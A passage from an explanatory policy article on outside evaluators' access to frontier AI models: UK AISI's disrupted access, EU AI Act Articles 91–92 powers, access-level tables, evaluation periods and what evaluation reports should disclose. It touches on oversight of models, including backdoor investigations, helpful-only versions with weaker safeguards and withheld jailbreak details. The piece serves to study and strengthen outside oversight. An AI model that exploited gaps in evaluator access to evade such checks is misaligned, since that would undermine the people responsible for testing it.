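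On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg report, said this reversed a US policy that had required White House approval first. Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. He said he was confident that AISI could test the latest models, but cautioned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

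The extent of the restoration is unclear. The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the September reports had been about Anthropic and OpenAI. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. A day after Narayan's announcement, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the unpublished US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

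Governments can do deeper research on open models without anyone's permission. AISI can download the weights, fine-tune the models and read their activations. In its cyber tests, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Research on them could help AISI develop methods for studying more capable systems. But it can't reveal a flaw particular to Mythos 5.1, and its findings would come too late to affect the release of a closed model with similar skills.

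### What the European Union can require

In the EU, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand information and documents from developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, evaluate the models. RUSI contrasts this published legal basis with the US, where the threshold for previews is classified.

The AI Office can use Article 92 to check whether a developer is complying with the Act when the information obtained under Article 91 isn't enough. It can also use the article to investigate systemic risks, meaning serious risks that a powerful model could spread across the EU, especially after its scientific panel raises an alert.

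An evaluation could proceed as follows:

1. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
2. The AI Office consults the European AI Board, which represents the member states.
3. The Commission requests access and states its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline for providing access and the possible fines.
4. The AI Office's staff or independent experts evaluate the model.

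When evaluating a general-purpose AI model under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request access through programming interfaces "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission must also adopt detailed rules for these evaluations, including how it chooses and involves independent experts.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it.

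Article 92 mentions source code but not activations, gradients, fine-tuning or weights. An interface for reading activations seems to fit the phrase "technical means". A demand for a copy of the weights would be harder to justify, because the Commission could often get the same evidence without one. Developers could contest a demand for either, but the Act's confidentiality rules, which protect trade secrets, don't give them a general right to refuse.

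The power is also narrower than a right to do research. The AI Office could request the access it needed to investigate a suspected backdoor, but it might struggle to tie a two-year study of how a model works to compliance or a particular systemic risk. The Act doesn't require developers to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, either.

A legal power may also make voluntary cooperation harder. According to RUSI, developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. AISI can't fine a company for what it finds, which may help explain why OpenAI gave it so much access in 2025. But AISI's position in September 2026 shows the drawback of relying on goodwill. A government might do better with a voluntary research partnership backed by a power to inspect if the partnership breaks down.

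Even the EU's legal power to demand access might not be enough to get it if the US government objected, because the AI Act cannot cancel an American order. If the Commission had requested access to Mythos 5 while the June directive was in force, Anthropic could have faced both that demand and an American order not to give foreign nationals access.

### "Appropriate" access and evaluation time

Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they are complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to giving the outside evaluators they bring in "appropriate" access, information and time. Evaluations by the AI Office fall under Article 92 of the Act instead.

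Under the Code, "appropriate" can mean current best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to their three access levels.

| The Code's standard | Suggested access level | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | AL1: mainly queries, with minimal information | A minor update or a model with low systemic risk |
| State of the art | AL2: some deeper access, including fine-tuning | A significant jump in capabilities |
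| More innovative processes | AL3: full access to internals, with detailed information | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

This is their interpretation and has no legal force. The Code itself doesn't tie a standard to a particular list of permissions, so a developer and an evaluator could both claim to follow it while expecting very different access.

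The Code is more specific about time, but actual periods vary widely.

| Arrangement | Time |
|---|---|
| AISI's and Apollo Research's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | A week or less |
| Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 3 days |
| The Code of Practice | At least 20 business days for most evaluations |
| US previews of covered models | Up to 30 days |
| Transluce's embedded project at OpenAI | 6 weeks |
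| Apollo Research's embedded project at OpenAI | 4 months |

Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, minus any public holidays, so the longest preview under the US order is about as long as the period the Code treats as a minimum. A preview could also be much shorter, and the reviewing agencies may have to share it.

Not all evaluators got more time with models in 2026. Apollo had less time with Astra than evaluators could have had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier. The embedded projects last much longer, but they are limited to particular problems, and a model may be released before the work is finished.

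### The public record

The table lists what each government is known to have received or can require. "Not public" means that public sources don't establish whether the government has that access. The government may have it confidentially.

| Kind of access | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Documented before and after release; voluntary | Documented before release; voluntary; disrupted in September 2026, according to news reports | Can require; use not public |
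| Models with weaker safeguards | Documented; voluntary | Documented for OpenAI in 2025; voluntary | Not named in Article 92; use not public |
| Details of safeguards | Anthropic's classifiers in 2025; voluntary | OpenAI's prototypes, policies and monitoring models, and Anthropic's classifiers, in 2025; voluntary | Can require information; use not public |
| The model's reasoning | Not public | Summaries for Astra, often missing; raw reasoning not public | Not named in Article 92; use not public |
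| Fine-tuning | Not public | Not public | Not named in Article 92; use not public |
| Activations and gradients | Not public | Not public | Not named in Article 92; use not public |
| A copy of the weights | Not public for safety tests | Not public | Not named in Article 92; use not public |
| Training data | Not public | Not public | Can require information about it; use not public |
| Source code | Not public | Not public | Can require; use not public |
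| Evaluation time | Up to 30 days promised for covered models | A week or less for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025; voluntary | Not public |

The copy of o3 at Los Alamos doesn't change the entry for weights, because OpenAI supplied it mainly for the laboratory to use.

### Is deep access still rare?

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that developers often restricted outside evaluators to queries and appeared to share only minimal information about training data. The same month, Brundage and colleagues wrote that most third-party assessments relied on publicly available information and products. They described their lowest assurance level, AAL-1, as the peak of current practice.

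Those descriptions no longer fit the private evaluators with the best access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI promised its four embedded evaluators access to checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on the project. This is a substantial change, although it won't be clear how much of this material the evaluators received until they report it.

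There is no comparable public evidence for governments. CAISI and AISI have received pre-release models with weaker safeguards, which is more access than an ordinary customer gets. But neither body's published arrangements show that it can inspect a frontier model's activations or search its training data. As far as outsiders can tell, the January judgments still hold for government evaluators.

The US government is also encouraging companies to use private evaluators. OpenAI linked its embedded projects to a voluntary accord that it and other companies signed with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met six signatories on 3 December, and that these companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Each company is also to aim for an independent board committee to review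 compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors might see more than CAISSI does, but the companies will hire them, and the milestones don't include giving the government the auditors' full findings.

### What an evaluator should disclose

A published verdict is hard to interpret if readers don't know what the evaluator could do. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard report that covers an audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A government evaluator's report should also specify the access behind the verdict:

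- the exact model version, and whether the developer changed it before release
- which filters were on, and whether the evaluator had a helpful-only version
- the permissions the evaluator used, and any it requested but didn't get
- the documents and data it inspected, as distinct from the developer's unverified statements
- the number of working days, evaluators and queries, and the computing power available
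- which other agencies took part
- who could see the tests, redact the report or delay its publication.

In one METR evaluation, OpenAI attested that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. This is useful, but it is weaker evidence than letting METR read those results. A report should therefore identify it as an assurance from OpenAI, since a short summary can easily blur the difference between evidence and an unverified statement.

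An agency might report that a model "showed no ability to assist a cyberattack". A more informative version might read: "We tested a pre-release version for 12 working days with its cyber filters off. We ran 2,000 attempts on 40 tasks, and none succeeded. We could read summaries of its reasoning, but the developer refused to let us fine-tune it." Readers could then see that the result is weak evidence about what the model could do after further training.

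Auditors should explain in their report when its findings stop applying. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the assumptions their findings depend on, and that the findings lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A new system prompt might require repeating only a few tests, while further reinforcement learning could call for a new evaluation.

Some details, such as classified questions or a working jailbreak, have to remain secret, but an agency can still disclose what kind of access it had. For example, it can say it had a helpful-only model for 12 days without revealing what it asked. If even the list of permissions is classified, the agency could give the full report to cleared legislators and say publicly that readers can't assess how deep the test went. The public could then treat a favourable verdict with caution.
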